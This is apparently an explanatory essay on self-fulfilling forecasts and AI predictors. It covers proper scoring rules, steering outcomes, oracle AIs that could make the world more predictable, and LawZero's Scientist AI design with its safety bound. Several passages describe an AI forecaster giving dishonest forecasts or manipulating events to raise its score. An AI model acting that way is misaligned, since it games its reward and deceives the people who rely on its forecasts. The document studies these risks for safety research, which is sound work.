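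Scores can also favor one outcome over the other. Suppose the expert loses an extra point whenever a bank has a run. The score is still strictly proper, because a penalty that the forecast cannot affect gives no reason to change the forecast. But if the forecast does affect the outcome, the expert strongly prefers the honest forecast of 10 percent, which averages −0.19, to the honest forecast of 90 percent, which averages −0.99.

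This may be an easy way to make steering beneficial for a single bank, but someone has to decide which outcomes are good and how good they are. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a system rewarded for bringing about desirable outcomes is really an agent with a goal rather than a predictor. Its developers have to specify that goal correctly.

### Steering through a decision

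A forecaster can sometimes steer outcomes without ever being shown to be wrong. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster predicts a terrible jam there, which sends every driver to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecast for Route B is accurate, and the forecaster isn't penalized for the false forecast for Route A because nobody takes that road.

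Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, and Boeken and colleagues both use a numerical example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A company chooses between two projects, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with 25 percent. It asks an expert about both, picks the one with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. If the expert is honest, the company picks the better project and the expert's expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the expert says 20 percent for the better project and is honest about the other, the company picks the worse one and the expert's expected score rises to about −0.19. The company scores only the honest forecast, so every scored forecast in its records is accurate.

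The forecast here affects only which project the company chooses, not either project's chance of success. Boeken and colleagues prove that, even in such cases, no ordinary score of practical interest guarantees accurate forecasts for every way a decision-maker might respond. To rule out the problem, the company has to know more about how it will choose, or change how it scores the forecasts.

### From one bank to a predictable world

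Some AI safety researchers have proposed building "oracle" AIs, which would make predictions but not pursue goals in the world. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* argues that oracles that maximize a proper score would "essentially act like agents", because they would choose their forecasts partly to shape events.

Suppose an AI forecasts whether each person in a country will move house next year. Ten percent of people move, and the AI cannot tell who will, so it forecasts a 10% chance for everyone and averages −0.09 per person on the quadratic score. If nobody could move, it could forecast a zero chance for everyone and score a perfect 0. It could also raise its score by learning more about people, but nobody could tell from the score alone whether the AI had learned more or had restricted people's choices.

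Hubinger and colleagues take the argument to its extreme by noting that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones. The AI would need enough influence to make people's lives more predictable, enough understanding to see how, and a tendency to choose forecasts for their expected scores. It would not need to hate anyone or plan beyond its current forecast. A single yes-or-no forecast is unlikely to give it that much influence, but the effects of many forecasts could add up.

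Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refused to act on forecasts that led somewhere terrible, this would favor predictable futures that look good to the people reading the forecast, and people are poor judges of complicated futures far from their own experience. People may also help bring about a future they can see is bad. If an AI forecasts that a share price will fall, every shareholder may prefer that nobody sells, but each is still better off selling before the others do.

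The argument is weaker for an AI with a narrow task. An AI scored only on its forecasts of whether one bank will fail gains nothing by making the rest of the world predictable, except where this affects the bank. Predictability also isn't always bad. If a vaccine eradicates a disease, next year's number of cases is very easy to forecast. The worry is that the score rewards both eradicating a disease and removing people's freedom, because both make the future easier to forecast, so whether steering does good or harm depends on which is easier to do.

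### An incentive is not a motive

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the expert tries to maximize its score. This is reasonable for a human who is paid by the score and understands how it works. It is less clearly reasonable for an AI, because training a system with a score does not necessarily make it try to maximize that score.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem for language models trained on historical data. The model did not exist when those data were produced, so its forecasts could not have influenced them, and training rewarded neither steering outcomes nor ignoring its own influence. How the model behaves once people start acting on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalizes to a situation that training did not cover. The historical data also include many people who reasoned about the effects of their own predictions, and the model may have learned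 to imitate them.

Training on live outcomes need not reward steering either. Developers can adjust each forecast towards what actually happened, treating the outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to fixed points rather than the highest-scoring forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson made the same argument earlier in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Developers do reward steering if they instead try different forecasts and reinforce whichever score best.

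Hudson lists several ways an AI could end up steering outcomes even if its developers never intended it to. It might compare possible forecasts by their expected scores before choosing one, either because the developers built it that way or because it learned to. It might generalize badly from historical data. Developers might also use a training method that does not rely on gradual adjustments, or select among finished models.

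Selection among models is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a company tests two models on separate groups of banks like the one in the table, and one always forecasts 60 percent while the other, dishonestly, always forecasts 80 percent. The dishonest model scores better by 0.008 per forecast on average, so a company that keeps the higher-scoring model will tend to keep the dishonest one, even if neither was trained to steer. But chance affects the scores much more than this, and each model would need about 5,500 forecasts before the difference reached two standard errors. A lender could collect that many outcomes in a year, but a company testing ten-year forecasts would have to make thousands of them and then wait ten years to compare the scores.

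## The view that an AI predictor can be trained with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators accept that an AI maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions would be a concern, because it might try to make the world more predictable (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). They also accept that an AI with no aim except to be correct could choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to give. They propose building a predictor that gets no reward for anything that happens after it makes a forecast. They call it Scientist AI, after an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it.

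One of their safeguards in 2025 was to ask the predictor about a world in which its answer has no effect, for example because someone deletes it immediately. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, since people ask in order to read the answer. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 30 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and 0.2 + 0.5p if someone publishes a forecast of p. Under this safeguard, the predictor answers 30 percent, but publishing that answer raises the chance to 35 percent.

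*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design that accounts for the effect of publishing a forecast. The paper uses "disinterested" to mean that the predictor has no stake in which outcomes its forecasts bring about. In the design, software first rewrites the training data, a neural network then learns to estimate probabilities from the rewritten data, and a separate program called the scaffold decides what to publish. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is working on such a system.

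### Separating facts from claims

People often write to persuade, and a model trained to imitate their text may learn to do the same. For example, a bank's chairman may try to stop a run by announcing that deposits are safe. A model that imitates the chairman has learned to choose forecasts for their effects, even if its developers never rewarded it for doing so.

The first stage is meant to prevent this by sorting the data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a computed result, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a source said and when. The announcement becomes "the chairman said on 3 March that deposits are safe", which is true even if the deposits are unsafe.

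Whether the deposits are safe is then a hidden variable, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that they are. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that could explain what people said, and must always include the possibility that those people were right. A single hidden fact, such as a pile of bad loans, may explain the chairman's announcement, an auditor's resignation and a falling share price. Learning about banks should therefore help the predictor more than learning how chairmen talk.

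So far this stage is a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. Outside science, almost all the data would be communication acts, so the predictor would rarely see a confirmed fact about markets or politics. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will still learn what a factual question means there, and suggest testing whether its answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the introduction to an interview by Rob Wiblin, reports that critics also worry other AI is advancing so fast that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

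### A target fixed in advance

In the second stage, the network learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The prior gives some probability to every causal model of the world that someone could write down, with shorter models getting more, and the data shift probability towards the models that explain them best. Once the developers have fixed the prior and the dataset, each well-posed question has exactly one correct answer, and the network's loss is zero only if it gives that answer to every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest. It can be wrong if the data are poor, but it doesn't choose its answers for the effects they would have.

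They also require consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause in the world, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to cause. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as comparing saved versions of the network by how well their published forecasts turned out. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

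They make the idea precise by imagining that someone swaps possible futures that are equally likely under the prior. Training should treat a predictor and its swapped version exactly the same way. In their example, a marker moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25 and 75 percent, so any forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could bring the marker to position 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right.

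A predictor that treats left and right alike cannot steer toward 10, because it would have to push right from both −5 and 5. If it forecasts a 75 percent chance of a step to the right at −5, it must forecast a 25 percent chance of one at 5.

The predictor can, however, push towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap, which matters for the worry about predictable worlds. Suppose the predictor forecasts a 75 percent chance of a step towards zero everywhere except at zero itself, where it must forecast 50 percent. The marker then spends about 93 percent of its time within two steps of zero. With forecasts of 50 percent everywhere, it would typically be about 10 steps away after 100 steps, and further away later. The steering forecasts are exactly right and also earn a better quadratic score, with a long-run average of about −0.21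 instead of −0.25. The symmetry therefore prevents a preference for right over left, but only the broader ban on rewarding consequences covers a preference for predictable futures.

### Asking about each possible forecast

When a forecast is self-fulfilling, several answers can be correct. The design still gives each question one correct answer by specifying which forecast is published. The scaffold requests the chance of a bank run if the system published 10 percent, then the chance if it published 20 percent, and so on. Together, the answers give the response function.

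The predictor has to treat publication as an intervention, not as evidence. A good forecaster gives high figures to weak banks, so someone who hears a forecast of 90 percent would normally conclude that the bank is weak. But the scaffold's question is what depositors would do if they read that figure and the bank were exactly as strong as it is now. Setting the published forecast in this way may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

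In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that accounts for its own influence may have an incentive to make its estimates come true. They think questions of this kind can remove the incentive, but they call answering them accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. This would help the predictor learn that forecasts have effects, though people in a small experiment may not react as a whole country's depositors would.

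*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that an AI can't find the correct causal model from data alone, because that takes either actions or causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. The training data can also include experiments people have run. The objection therefore shows that the predictor needs experimental results, but not that it has to run the experiments itself.

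### Forecasting ten years ahead

Developers who score an AI's ten-year forecasts on what happens have to wait ten years, and the forecasts can affect the outcomes in the meantime. The Scientist AI design avoids both problems by basing a forecast's loss on its distance from the posterior, which the prior and the existing data already determine. Developers can therefore train the predictor on questions about 2036 and finish that round of training long before then. Making an outcome more likely cannot lower the loss, whether the outcome is a day or a decade away.

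The horizon still matters for accuracy. The predictor can learn about the distant future only from records of the past, so the design requires every future event to follow some causal mechanism that also operated in the past. This is reasonable for planets but less so for depositors and investors, whose reactions, as Lucas and Soros both argued, change with policies and with their theories of the world. No records exist of how the public reacts to an AI forecaster that almost everyone trusts.

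Nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues claim only that the predictor approaches it with enough computing power, and that the posterior improves with more data. So an honest ten-year forecast might often be close to "don't know", which is safe but of limited use to someone planning a power station.

### The safety bound

The trained network only approximates the posterior, so it will make errors, which could in principle add up to a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of this. Developers first specify a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a safety check in place, raises the odds of that event by more than a chosen factor compared with publishing nothing.

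Now consider all the networks that the random starting weights could produce, sorted into narrow bands by their loss. The theorem states that, at any point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ largest dangerous share in any band × enrichment.

Enrichment is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous, and enrichment is at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

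The proof is only a few lines long, and the hard part is showing that the two factors are small. To argue that dangerous predictors are rare, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety. Causing severe harm to 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

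They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent. The errors could easily be related, since a predictor that generally underrates slow psychological harm would make most of the 10,000 errors for the same reason. The theorem depends on the share of dangerous predictors among networks that predict well, which is also very hard to measure because a network with random weights almost never predicts well.

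The limit on enrichment is an assumption, supported by the argument that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors and so could favour them only by accident. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. They also describe a weaker result that does not need the assumption. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the safety check works well enough for the posterior itself. This result gives no guarantee about a predictor that is only partly trained.

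LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) treat Scientist AI as one of several partly independent layers of protection.

The bound also has limited relevance to self-fulfilling forecasts, because it covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single forecast may be enough to cause a bank run, even if it is perfectly accurate, so protection against such harms has to come from the scaffold.

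### After the first version

Developers will want to train new versions as the world changes. Bengio and colleagues allow later datasets to include events that followed earlier forecasts, as long as these events enter as ordinary observations. Training does not reward the earlier predictor for influencing these events, because it was trained only on the old dataset. If the next version starts from random weights, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe, only data carries over from the earlier one.

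Those data can still mislead the next version. If the first version's forecasts caused bank runs, the next version may wrongly learn that the banks were weak. As with the newspaper's forecasts, distinguishing runs caused by forecasts from runs caused by weakness would require different forecasts for similar banks, and a scaffold that treats similar banks alike won't produce them. The mistake could therefore pass from one version to the next even though no version has an incentive to make it.

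Developers might also keep the systems whose forecasts came true. The rules forbid this and require them to choose between versions using the fixed dataset or other fixed tests. But an accurate record is the most obvious reason to trust a forecaster, so ignoring one would take discipline. Customers can also switch to whichever company's forecasts have come true most often, and the training rules don't apply to them.

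This kind of selection can take thousands of forecasts, so it would be slow with ten-year ones. But a company could quickly collect enough one-month forecasts to choose a model, then use that model for ten-year forecasts too. Testing the models on events that happened before anyone used them would be safer, since their forecasts can't have affected those events.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

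Once the scaffold knows the response function, it looks for fixed points. If there are several, it has to choose one by explicit rules that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow a rule that selects the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, the scaffold would publish 10 percent for the bank with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent.

The safety check compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing. Suppose the bank has a 20 percent chance of a run if the system publishes nothing. A forecast of 90 percent would raise the odds of a run from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36, so the check would probably block it. A forecast of 10 percent lowers the odds and passes. Bengio and colleagues note that this comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option. Silence may not be cautious if the system normally publishes a forecast for every bank and depositors notice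 that one is missing.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice among fixed points could instead be made without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". On a natural reading, this is 60 percent, the fixed point closest to an even chance. Choosing without preferring one outcome to another can therefore do a lot of damage, since about 60 in every 100 such banks would have runs instead of 10.

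If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest error. At the school with the 60 percent cutoff for tutoring, a forecast just below 60 percent is wrong by 20 points, because 80 percent of the students graduate with tutors. A forecast of exactly 60 percent is wrong by 10 points, because 50 percent graduate without them. The scaffold would publish 60 percent, and the students would lose their tutors because of a rule based only on forecast error.

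So the design still requires a choice among self-fulfilling forecasts, but it makes that choice using rules that people can read and dispute instead of a neural network that nobody fully understands. This is an improvement, though whoever writes the rules can steer the outcomes, and a rule that minimizes harm works only if the predictor estimates harm well.

Heitzig wants to leave the AI no choice about what to report. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and answers of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each be accurate if the AI gave them. He argues that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking one, so it should report a set of probabilities. The set starts with the chance of success if the system refuses to answer. The system then adds the chance that would result from publishing that figure, and keeps adding the chance that would result from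 each answer a reader could take from the set, until no new probabilities appear.

For the bank whose chance of failure is 30 percent without a forecast and 0.2 + 0.5p with a forecast of p, this gives 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, approaching 40 percent. If readers act on the highest figure in a range, the system reports "30 to 40 percent", and the true chance is inside that range whichever figure in it they act on.

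For the bank with three fixed points and a 20 percent chance of a run without a forecast, the same method gives a range of 10 to 20 percent, which leaves out the fixed points at 60 and 90 percent. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which here gives 10 to 90 percent. Someone still has to choose which version to use. If depositors act on the highest figure in the published range, the chance of a run is 16 percent with the narrow range and 90 percent with the wide one.

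## Does influence grow with the horizon?

How much a forecaster can gain by steering depends on its influence, α, so it matters whether α is larger for distant outcomes. No published study seems to have tested this directly, so the arguments on both sides rest on models and on evidence about related questions. One argument that α grows with the horizon is that people have longer to react to a ten-year forecast than to a one-week forecast.

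Let α(h) be the slope of the response function when the outcome is h years away. The hypothesis is that the absolute value of α(h) increases with h for the same forecaster, audience and kind of outcome. These must be held fixed because ten-year questions usually differ from one-year questions in other ways. For example, people want short-term forecasts of share prices and long-term forecasts of the climate, and the two would differ in influence even if the horizon had no effect.

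A forecaster can lengthen the horizon by choosing a later target year or by forecasting the same year earlier. For example, they could forecast bank failures in 2027 and 2036, making both forecasts in 2026, or they could forecast failures in 2036 twice, once in 2026 and again in 2035. The second comparison is cleaner because both forecasts are about the same banks and the same economy.

### Total effect, share and foreseeable effect

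"Influence" can refer to three quantities that may move in different directions as the horizon lengthens. The total effect is how much the outcome changes when the forecast changes. The share is the size of this effect relative to everything else that changes the outcome. The foreseeable effect is the part of the total effect that the forecaster can predict when making the forecast, and the only part they can use deliberately.

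Suppose a city forecasts how many homes it will need, and a high forecast eventually leads developers to build 10,000 more homes than a low one would. Each year they build a fifth of the extra homes still to come. Interest rates, migration and other causes also raise or lower the number of homes by about 2,000 in a typical year, independently of the forecast and of what happened the year before. The last column gives the chance that the city ends up with more homes than it would have expected after a low forecast.

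| Years | Extra homes due to the high forecast | Typical variation from other causes | Ratio | Chance of exceeding the low-forecast figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 5 | 6,700 | 4,500 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 10 | 8,900 | 6,300 | 1.4 | 92% |
| 20 | 9,900 | 8,900 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 14,100 | 0.7 | 76% |

The total effect grows for as long as developers keep building, but the share peaks after five or six years and then falls, because other causes keep adding up after the forecast's effect has levelled off. After a low forecast, the chance in the last column would be 50 percent at every horizon. So the high forecast raises this chance by 43 points at five years but only 26 at fifty, although it has produced more homes by then. For a yes-or-no question, α behaves like the share rather than the total effect.

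*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) formalizes the share. In its framework, a fraction w of the data comes from an outside source that the model cannot affect, and the rest reacts to the model, as if a fraction w of banks had fully insured deposits and their depositors ignored forecasts. This multiplies the model's influence on the data as a whole by 1 − w. If w rises with the horizon, both the total effect and the share fall, unlike in the housing example, where outside causes add to the forecast's effect without replacing any of it.

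A larger outside fraction also makes retraining more likely to settle. If ρ is 1.5, the original theorem gives no guarantee, but if half the data comes from outside, the effective value is 0.75, and each round of retraining moves the model closer to the stable one. But the outside source may itself be changing, and then the stable model keeps moving. Lee and Zrnic prove that the extra loss from retraining is then limited by the total distance the stable model moves. Over a long horizon, this distance could be large even if the model has almost no influence.

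The foreseeable effect can be zero even when the total effect is large. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an expert who is unsure how people will react can average the possible response functions and use the result as f. For the bank with a fixed point of 60 percent, an expert who knows that α is 0.4 scores best with a forecast of 80 percent, as calculated earlier. If the expert thinks α is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, the average slope is zero and the best-scoring forecast is the honest 60 percent, although publishing any other number would certainly change the bank's chances. If the expert is 75 percent sure that α is 0.4 rather than −0.4, the average slope is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is about 63 percent.

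(A company that keeps whichever model has scored best can reward effects that no model foresaw, so this limit applies only to deliberate steering.)

### Reasons to expect growth

The simplest argument that influence grows with the horizon is that people take time to react. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic probably settles into a new pattern within hours of a navigation system changing its recommendations, but that borrowers may take years to work out how to respond to a bank's lending model. A forecast can't influence anything that happens before people can react to it. This excludes only the next few minutes for a traffic forecast, but may exclude most of the first year for a lending forecast.

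Some reactions to a forecast are slow, so they can change the outcome only if the horizon is long. Perdomo gives the example of climate forecasts, which shape policies that affect future weather patterns. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can't affect the weather this way. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, an essay on influential predictors, the law professor Levmore (2026) observes that if the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, firms will build fewer factories and a recession becomes more likely. Firms can cancel a furniture order in a week, but a decision about a factory affects output only years later, and a new law can take as long to have an effect.

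Reactions can also prompt further reactions. In one of Levmore's examples, a politician warns that the enemy will attack unless the country builds up its military. The country does so, and the enemy responds by arming itself or by striking first. In another, a company advertises successfully and its competitors copy it, which may leave them all worse off. These later reactions take time, but they don't always add to the effect of the first. An investment tip may look good at first but bad once competitors have imitated the company it recommended.

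Forecasters usually repeat or revise their long-range forecasts. In Chan's model, a forecast moves the true probability a fraction α of the way towards the forecast probability. Suppose the true probability of an event is 50 percent, the forecaster says 80 percent, and α is 0.05. The forecast raises the probability to 51.5 percent. If the forecaster repeats it every month and α stays the same, the probability reaches about 64 percent after a year and 79 percent after five. This surely overstates the effect of repetition, since people who have already heard a number many times have little reason to react to it again, although a forecaster who revises the number each month gives them something new to react to.

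Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a scheme that relies on such repetition. Suppose an AI model tries hard only on questions whose answers arrive within a month, and in August its developers want to know who will win an election in November. They ask the model to predict the answer it will give in September, when it will be asked to predict its October answer about who will win. They score each answer against the next one, and the October answer against the result. Each forecast has a horizon of one month, but the chain lasts three months and gives the model three chances to influence the election.

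Arun warns that such forecasts could fulfil themselves. Several AI companies might ask the system whether their competitors will release models cautiously, hear that they won't, and all speed up as a result. But Arun thinks it would be quite hard to shape the world deliberately by repeatedly answering the same question, unless the answers already had a lot of influence.

### Populations that react gradually

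The original theory of performative prediction doesn't cover any of this, because it assumes that people react fully to each new model before the developer collects more data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*. In their "stateful" version, the data in each period depend on both the current model and the previous period's data.

One of their examples is a population that moves only part of the way towards its new state each period:

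new data = (1 − δ) × previous data + δ × data that people would eventually produce under the current model

If δ is 0.2 and a period is a year, people close a fifth of the remaining gap each year. After one year they have made 20 percent of the change, after three years 49 percent, and after ten years 89 percent. When δ is 1, they react immediately, as in the original theory.

In another example, five groups of equal size hear about a new model at different times, and each reacts a year after the one before. The reaction grows by a fifth of its final size every year and is complete in year five. A slow reaction like this is therefore no reason to expect a forecast to have more influence at twenty years than at five.

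Influence can also build up because this year's outcome affects next year's. Brown and colleagues give an example in which

new outcome = 1 + ε × previous outcome + ε × prediction.

If ε is 0.4, raising the prediction by one unit raises the next outcome by 0.4. If the higher prediction stays in place, the effect grows to 0.56 in the second period, because the first increase carries over, and eventually reaches 0.67. If ε is 0.6, the effect starts at 0.6 and eventually reaches 1.5. Retraining would then make the predictions grow without limit, even though a developer who measured the influence after one period would find 0.6, which is below 1, and expect retraining to settle. In this example, retraining settles only if ε is below 0.5, the value at which the long-run influence reaches 1.

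Brown and colleagues prove that retraining still converges in general if the carry-over and the immediate reaction are both weak enough. They also consider waiting until people have finished reacting before retraining. When groups react at different times, both approaches take a similar number of periods to converge, but waiting needs fewer rounds of training.

A developer who wants the best model for the long run does not necessarily have to wait for the long run. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, use the example of loan applicants who need time to open new credit lines. Their method estimates two quantities from recent data: how much the model affects the next period's data, and how much of each period's data carries over to the next. In the simplest case,

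long-run influence = immediate influence / (1 − carry-over).

If the immediate influence is 0.1 and 80 percent of the influence carries over from one step to the next, the long-run influence is 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. In the paper's simulations, the method did considerably better than earlier ones that ignored the delay. But the method works only if people keep reacting by the same rule, which becomes less plausible as the period lengthens.

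Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend in any way on the entire history of models. Their example is a music service whose listeners' tastes come from years of recommendations, not just the latest playlist. Their guarantee for no-regret algorithms carries over to this setting. But it holds whether the recommendations have changed people's tastes a lot or hardly at all, so it doesn't help measure influence.

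### A worked example

The gradual reaction can be combined with the earlier formula for the best-scoring forecast. Suppose a forecaster keeps the same forecast in public view until the outcome, the influence would eventually reach 0.5, and people close a fifth of the remaining gap each year. Then

α(h) = 0.5(1 − 0.8^h).

Suppose also that the fixed point is 60 percent at every horizon and the forecaster earns the quadratic score. The last column of the table shows how much the forecaster gains, on average, by giving the best-scoring forecast instead of the honest 60 percent.

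| Horizon | Influence α | Best-scoring forecast | True probability after it | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 61% | 60% | 0.0001 |
| 3 years | 0.24 | 65% | 61% | 0.0012 |
| 5 years | 0.34 | 70% | 63% | 0.0034 |
| 10 years | 0.45 | 100% | 78% | 0.0185 |

As the horizon lengthens from one year to ten, the influence grows about 4.5-fold, but the gain from steering grows roughly 150-fold. At one year, the dishonest forecast is about one point too high, and few people would notice or care. At ten years, it is 22 points too high, because the forecaster calls the outcome certain when it has a 78% chance of happening.

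These numbers are assumptions, chosen to illustrate how the incentive could change with the horizon. The final influence of 0.5 is especially important because, under the quadratic score, a forecast of 0 or 100 percent always scores best once α reaches 0.5. If the final influence were 0.3, the best-scoring forecast at ten years would be 66 percent, and it would never exceed 67.5 percent at any horizon. Using the model to warn about ten-year forecasts therefore requires arguing that their influence is large, not only that it grows.

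### Reasons to expect fading

The worked example assumes that the forecast stays in force for ten years. If the forecaster instead replaces it after a year with a neutral one, its influence in the same gradual model shrinks with the horizon instead of growing. The influence is 0.10 after one year, then falls as people drift back, to 0.08 after two years and 0.013 after ten. With so little influence, the best-scoring ten-year forecast is 60.1 percent.

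A forecaster who updates the forecast every year is in between. In this model, ten annual forecasts have a combined influence of 0.45 on the final outcome, but three-quarters of it comes from the last five, and the most recent forecast alone contributes 0.10. An organisation that publishes consistently high forecasts for ten years could therefore have a lot of influence, even though its first forecast had almost none. Which case applies depends on whether people do something lasting in response to a forecast. For example, a factory built because of a forecast remains after the forecast is forgotten, whereas depositors who take their money out of a bank that survives can put it back the next month.

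People can also stop believing the forecaster. In another of Levmore's examples, a teacher warns a student that they are likely to fail an exam, so the student works harder and passes. The teacher was right to give the warning but now looks like a poor judge, and other students may ignore the next one. A forecaster may therefore lose influence through self-defeating warnings and gain it through self-fulfilling forecasts. Levmore notes, though, that the student may also thank the teacher, so a self-defeating warning doesn't always harm the forecaster.

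Influence does not grow with the horizon when the outcome cannot respond to a forecast. Levmore remarks that icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning, so α stays at zero however far ahead the captain looks. The ship's route does respond, so a forecast of a collision has influence. Most forecasters of human affairs also have little influence. Levmore observes that the market rarely responds to a single investment manager, although many people act on the predictions of a famous investor who has done well before.

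Competition is one reason for such differences. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a firm's power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by its choice of predictive model. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none at all, because people can leave a firm that makes demands on them. Their definition covers an action taken at one point in time, so it doesn't include a horizon. But people who depend on one forecaster this year may have switched to another by 2036, in which case competition would make influence shrink with time.

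Distant forecasts may also prompt less action. Levmore notes that most politicians serve short terms, while the disasters they might prevent can be far in the future. A mayor who hears that a flood is likely in thirty years can leave it to a later mayor, who will have newer forecasts. If every mayor waits until five years before the flood, a thirty-year forecast has no more influence than a five-year one, and probably less.

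The direction of influence can even reverse as the horizon grows. If a well-known forecaster predicts that house prices will rise, some people will buy early, which pushes prices up. Over several years, builders respond to the higher prices by building more homes, which pushes prices down. The slope is positive at six months and might be negative at five years. If so, it would pass through zero at some horizon in between, where the forecast would have no net influence on prices even though people were reacting to it strongly.

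### Can anyone foresee effects ten years away?

A forecaster planning to steer a distant outcome needs to predict the effects of its own forecast, which is harder than predicting how things will turn out. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on Manifund, calls predictions of effects "impact" forecasts and predictions of outcomes "state" forecasts. A state forecast might give next decade's inflation, while an impact forecast would give the difference between inflation if the central bank takes a particular action and inflation if it doesn't. Most forecasting research has studied state forecasts.

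State forecasts can have some skill at long range. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that predictability tends to fall with time, but at different rates for different subjects.

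*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six statistical models on ten economic variables and found that simple models were reasonably well calibrated at horizons of 10 and 25 years. One of these was a random walk, which assumes that a variable's next step is unrelated to its previous ones. A random walk is calibrated because it gives suitably wide ranges. It contains no information about what causes the variable to change, so a forecaster could match its performance without knowing how the forecast itself would affect the variable.

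There is less evidence about impact forecasts. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* used randomised trials in development economics to estimate how quickly uncertainty about an action's effects rises over 1 to 20 years. Publishing a forecast is also an action, so the same approach could in principle apply. But the organisers of a development programme usually know whom they are trying to help and how, while a forecast may reach people its author never considered.

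To add fading to the worked example, we multiply α(h) by 0.9^h, so that a further tenth of the influence disappears each year. The influence then peaks at about 0.20 after five years and falls to 0.16 after ten and 0.06 after twenty. The best-scoring forecast rises from 61 percent at one year to about 63 percent at five, then returns to 61 percent by year twenty. Steering moves the true probability by less than one percentage point at every horizon.

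The same multiplication can describe a forecaster who is less able to predict its own effects at longer horizons. Suppose the total effect lasts, as in the first version of the model, but the forecaster becomes less sure whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the probability. A forecaster who is 67 percent sure of the direction at ten years, and 56 percent sure at twenty, has the same average slope as in the fading model and therefore the same best-scoring forecast. But its forecasts still have large effects, which neither it nor anyone else has planned. More capable forecasters might be able to predict their effects further ahead, so this limit on steering could weaken as forecasters improve, while a limit that comes from people forgetting would not.

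### Data that would decide

To tell whether influence lasts or fades, researchers would have to vary forecasts on purpose and follow the outcomes for years. Suppose an agency randomly gave similar towns a forecast of 50 or 70 percent for some event and kept each forecast in place. After one year, the event would be 2.0 percentage points more common in the towns with the higher forecast if influence lasts, and 1.8 points more common if it fades. After ten years, the differences would be 8.9 and 3.1 points.

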